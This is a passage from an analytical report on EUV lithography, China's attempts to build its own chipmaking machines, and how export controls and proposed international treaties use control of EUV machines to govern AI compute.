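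The lack of EUV therefore limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number, at least for now. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow enough by 2028 that Huawei's main problem starts to shift from scarce memory to weak chips. Nvidia's newest designs use TSMC's N3P, which has twice the transistor density of N+3, and Epoch expects a twofold gap to last until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic vertically, but its first accelerator built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Meanwhile, it links many weaker chips into one system. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 such systems to over 370 customers.

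If the DUV machines already in China could make many times more AI dies than Huawei uses, the MATCH Act's ban on new sales would take years to have much effect on AI chips. Its limits on servicing could have an effect sooner, because the machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype that a team including former ASML engineers had completed in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory early that year. The account relies on a few anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The prototype filled most of a factory floor, taking up many times the space of ASML's machines. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips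 by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. The prototype also contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Around 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. This is a reasonable way to learn how a machine works, but it does not supply new parts for a production line.

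Optics are the main weakness, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. Small shortfalls in reflectivity compound from mirror to mirror. If each of ten mirrors reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, about half as much would reach the wafer. Poorly shaped mirrors would also blur the pattern, and a brighter light source would not fix that.

If China's machine produces a working chip in 2030, a commercial version could still take longer. ASML took 13 years to go from its first prototypes to products on sale, though China can study a finished design and hire people who worked on it. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML employee, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and the only question was how long it would take.

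### How bright the Chinese light sources are

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that its output is just over 15 watts, that 90% of its components are Chinese, and that commercial use is three to five years away. The company claims more than 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), but EconoTimes could not confirm that the unit on display was the model with those specifications.

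ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times as much as a 15-watt source, and the company is working towards 1,000 watts (Shilov, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, 2026). An otherwise identical ASML machine with a 15-watt source would probably expose fewer than a dozen wafers an hour instead of 230. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts with a different method, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

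*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites two South Korean professors who doubt that such announcements mean much. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, who specialises in EUV, said China may be trying to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He pointed out that a Korean company, Esol, could also claim an EUV source that had printed a pattern, but this would mean little for commercial production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects need results to show. Jo reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

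The professors' doubts about the light source are well founded, but the estimate of a decade seems less certain. The Shenzhen team works in secret, so what a start-up exhibits may not be the best China has. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese machines will probably arrive only after 2030, which could still be well under ten years away.

### China's own immersion machines

Chinese toolmakers have got further with DUV than with EUV. By July 2026 the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was producing the country's first immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The 2027 figure is less than a sixth of the roughly 130 that ASML can build in 2026. The first units will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for trials. A person familiar with the work said the machines needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's, according to The Standard's *China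 starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026).

Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay. Some of its engineers came from a start-up whose earlier prototype resembled a 2008 ASML model. The new machines need many Japanese components, and Tom's Hardware attributes this year's low output to delays in getting them. Japan could therefore slow the programme by restricting exports of these parts.

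A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presents the July news as embarrassing for that forecast. Five trial machines are hardly commercial scale, but 20 in regular use next year would make the forecast look much too slow.

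### Whether tighter controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML argues that further restrictions would push China to develop its own machines faster. Its chief financial officer said this in October 2026, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the news site Semafor the same in November. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose sales under tighter controls, but some evidence supports it.

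Chinese toolmakers used to have trouble winning customers, because a chipmaker that could buy from ASML had little reason to risk its output on an untested local machine. Export controls give chipmakers a reason to take that risk. Domestic equipment rose from about 10% of Chinese factories' purchases to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That period largely coincides with the American controls of October 2022. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic, which guarantees toolmakers buyers.

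The common reply is that China's drive was already under way before the 2022 controls. Reuters traces the EUV project to a six-year government initiative, and Beijing began a campaign to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. That weakens the claim that the 2022 controls started the effort, but earlier restrictions could still have done so. In 2019 the Dutch also let ASML's EUV licence lapse, and Washington put Huawei on its Entity List. Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry for years before that, but losing access to foreign suppliers may well have made the work more urgent.

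China is working with greater urgency but still lacks parts and know-how. The domestic share of lithography equipment was only 18% in 2025, mostly machines for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40% for etching and deposition equipment. Insiders told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

ASML's argument is therefore strongest for the DUV machines it can still sell. A Chinese chipmaker that loses access to them will have to buy from Aishengna, and the chipmaker's engineers will help find and fix the faults in Aishengna's machines. China already treats building an EUV machine as a national priority, so tighter controls can add little to its motivation, but they could make it harder to get the foreign parts the Shenzhen prototype depends on.

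## How AI governance proposals rely on EUV

Six months after ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapsed, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019). Khan called lithography machines, both EUV and immersion DUV, the main chokepoint in China's AI chip supply. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States withheld these machines, along with their advanced etching, deposition and inspection tools, Khan expected Chinese factories to end up making chips at 90 nm at best. Leading AI chips already used 16 nm or finer, so China would have to keep buying them from the United States and its allies.

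China could still buy immersion DUV machines for years afterwards, so nobody knows whether the 90 nm forecast was right. Khan also thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. With three years to go, that second forecast looks sound for EUV but less certain for immersion DUV, where a Chinese company has begun producing trial machines.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) extended the argument from China to AI governance in general. Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, so governments can find large clusters of them, count them and keep them from particular users. This is easier when the chips come from very few suppliers. EUV is one of the clearest examples of such concentration, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI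 chips and depends on ASML's machines.

The argument has four premises: frontier AI needs advanced chips in bulk, those chips need EUV, one company supplies the machines, and governments can make that company refuse a customer.

### How well the premises hold

Training the leading models takes enormous numbers of chips, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's models in three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute. Withholding hardware therefore delays a capability more than it prevents it. Sastry and colleagues raise the same possibility and suggest that societies use the extra time to prepare. The delay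 ends early if someone publishes or steals a trained model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

The link between advanced chips and EUV is the weakest part of the argument. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other methods might produce high-end chips at a significant loss of efficiency, and SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made without EUV when they wrote. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel argues that comparing raw arithmetic speed understates this loss. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. If each chip does less, a large model has to run on more chips and spends more time waiting for data to move between them.

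That reasoning is sound, but Patel's most dramatic figure, a 20-fold gap between two Nvidia generations in running certain models, is poor evidence about EUV because both generations use the same process node.

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is not in doubt, and the Dutch and American governments have used their power over the company to keep the machines out of China since 2019. But neither government has tried to stop ASML from supplying a factory in an allied country.

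### How many EUV machines a gigawatt takes

AI companies now measure their data centres by the electricity they draw. Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, has estimated how many EUV machines it takes to make a gigawatt's worth of chips each year.

A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers on TSMC's 3 nm process, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million exposures. Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to roughly 2 million, which implies about five EUV exposures per memory wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

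75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. The assumed speed looks low, because ASML rates its main current model at 230 wafers an hour. Slower speeds in practice probably explain part of the gap. Rated speeds assume a modest dose of light, but the finest layers often need more, and many machines in use are older and slower. Patel also leaves out future gains in speed to keep the calculation simple.

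The ceiling for 2030 follows from the number of machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026, and Patel expects ASML to add 70 this year, 80 next year and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could print 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. That would leave none for phones or PCs, so the real ceiling depends on how much of the fleet works on AI as well as on its speed:

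| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt | Yearly ceiling, all 700 on AI | Yearly ceiling, half on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel's assumption) | 3.4 | 207 GW | 103 GW |
| 150 | 1.7 | 414 GW | 207 GW |
| 230 (ASML's rating) | 1.1 | 635 GW | 317 GW |

The bottom row is unrealistic for a fleet that includes many older machines. ASML's expansion plans from July matter less than speed. If ASML met those plans and then held output steady, the total would rise to about 750 machines. Even the lowest figure in the table is five times the roughly 20 gigawatts Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. Patel thinks ASML's output won't become the main limit on AI compute until 2028 or 2029.

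A country with no EUV machines cannot make these chips, however many power stations it builds. It has to import them or make less efficient ones with DUV. Even a few machines getting past export controls would matter, because four in a factory able to use them could print about a gigawatt's worth of chips every year. If a Chinese-built machine ran at a tenth of the speed Patel assumes, the same output would take about 34 machines.

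### Whether EUV is the strongest chokepoint

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares steps in the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies treat markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

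| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | Not given |
| AI accelerators | One firm, 86% | Not given |

Squaring the 86% share gives the accelerator market a concentration score of at least 7,400. The Taiwanese figure is a country's share, so it can't be used to calculate an index based on companies' shares.

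EUV ranks highest on the index, but the index is based only on who sells a product today. It leaves out how long a new supplier would take and how well buyers could manage with a substitute. The metal gallium scores 9,804 because China produces 99% of it, but gallium would be much easier to replace than EUV. Refineries outside China already process ores that contain it, and Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could yield five times current production if refineries installed the equipment to recover it. ASML took 18 years to develop EUV.

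High-bandwidth memory scores less than half as much as EUV, but it probably limits Huawei more at present. Ordinary memory is a poor substitute because, by Patel's figures, it delivers at most 0.13 terabytes a second along a strip of the processor's edge where a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5. A control on high-bandwidth memory works sooner than one on EUV, but it is also likely to lose its effect sooner because Chinese firms already make some of this memory without EUV machines.

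Fabrication is a chokepoint that partly depends on EUV. Huawei quickly lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, but SMIC could take over some of the work with DUV machines. A Chinese factory that obtained EUV machines would still lack TSMC's experience in using them. Controls on finished accelerators act fastest, causing shortages for AI developers within months, but they are the hardest to police because accelerators are small and companies ship millions of them. EUV machines are easier to police because only a few hundred exist, and each one travels in pieces on many planes and takes months to reassemble.

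EUV is therefore the strongest chokepoint over a decade, but memory and finished accelerators matter more over the next year or two.

EUV also works as a chokepoint only if the supplier refuses to sell. Akimitsu points out that a rise in the price of an input barely affects a product if the input is a small part of its cost. Patel puts the price of 3.5 EUV machines at $1.2 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, and the machines go on printing chips for years afterwards, so doubling their price would hardly slow anyone down.

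### What treaty proposals ask of EUV

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a trillion trillion operations and confines any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to monitored sites. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The commentary on the draft suggests that inspectors start with memory, logic chips, assembly and key inputs such as EUV machines.

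The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but any transfer of equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas equipment can produce chips for many. They worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

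Taken literally, this rule would let Beijing veto ASML's deliveries to Intel and Washington veto deliveries to SMIC, so China would help run the chokepoint instead of being its target. The draft also restricts research that advances AI chip manufacturing, which would presumably cover the Shenzhen prototype and further work on High-NA EUV.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that would let governments stop dangerous training runs. The proposal includes an international register of chipmaking equipment, with a top tier that covers EUV and High-NA machines, chip-design software, inspection tools, Zeiss's optics and Cymer's lasers. Suppliers would declare their stock, tag parts, log every transfer and accept inspections. Violators could lose access to the equipment.

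The list of examples omits immersion DUV, which is a serious gap because Huawei's accelerators depend on it. Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by covering all lithography equipment used for AI chips.

### The comparison with uranium enrichment

Both proposals borrow from nuclear agreements. A supervisor modelled on bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the Pause Button's register. Sastry and colleagues explain the analogy in most detail, comparing training a model to enriching uranium, with each chip as a centrifuge and each data centre as an enrichment plant. An EUV machine is more like the specialised tools for making centrifuges.

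EUV is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, which is that only one company makes EUV machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, covers goods with both civil and nuclear uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Chips are also harder to monitor than uranium because they do not give off radiation that inspectors can detect and measure. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas an EUV machine prints phone processors as well as AI chips, so inspectors who know where a machine is still do not know what it is making. Scher and colleagues reply that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits. This is reasonable, but it means inspectors need access to factories as well as a list of machines.

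Trained models have no nuclear equivalent. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the finished product, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. The nuclear rules also took decades and several crises to develop, and North Korea still built weapons with help from illegal supply networks. The nuclear analogy supports tracking EUV machines, but it gives little reason to think tracking them would be enough.

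### What equipment controls miss

Controls on equipment take years to have much effect. When the Dutch licence lapsed in 2019, SMIC's best process was 14 nm, which does not need EUV, so SMIC lost little at first. The loss grew as TSMC moved to 5 nm and then 3 nm. If very powerful AI arrives within two or three years, a new restriction on equipment would come too late to matter much. If it takes until the mid-2030s, China may have its own EUV machines. Patel expects that by 2030 China will have working EUV machines but will not be making them in quantity.

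Refusing to sell EUV machines also has no effect on chips that already exist, including any that smugglers bring into China. One reply is that old chips soon provide only a small share of total computing power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, cite a forecast that AI compute will grow tenfold in two years, after which the original chips would provide a tenth of the total.

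Whether that reply works depends on the purpose of the control. A government that wants to stay ahead of China cares about relative amounts, so a shrinking share is enough. A treaty against superintelligence has to account for any hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, whatever its share of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track down existing chips too. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but may have great difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

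A company can also get around the controls by renting chips in another country and training its model there. The proposed responses to this do not involve EUV. The draft treaty relies on monitoring the data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also ban rentals to countries outside the agreement.

### Slowing one country or limiting AI everywhere

Keeping EUV machines from China does not reduce the world's supply of AI chips. ASML sells all the machines it can make, so a machine China cannot buy goes to TSMC, Samsung or another customer. A worldwide limit on AI would have to restrict the machines those companies already own, and governments would have to constrain some of their own most valuable firms.

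Barnett and colleagues describe a plan of this kind, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They consider it feasible because advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check that the factories had shut down. A ban on new EUV machines would do much less to stop production, since existing machines would keep printing chips.

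Such a limit would also need China's agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both paused, someone else would probably catch up in only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

Using EUV to restrict China's chip production may conflict with using it to monitor chip production worldwide. Sastry and colleagues note that American export controls encourage the creation of a chip supply chain without American inputs, and China is already trying to build one. A monitoring body could now locate nearly every EUV machine from ASML's delivery records. Once China has its own EUV industry, that body would need the Chinese government's cooperation to count the machines made there.
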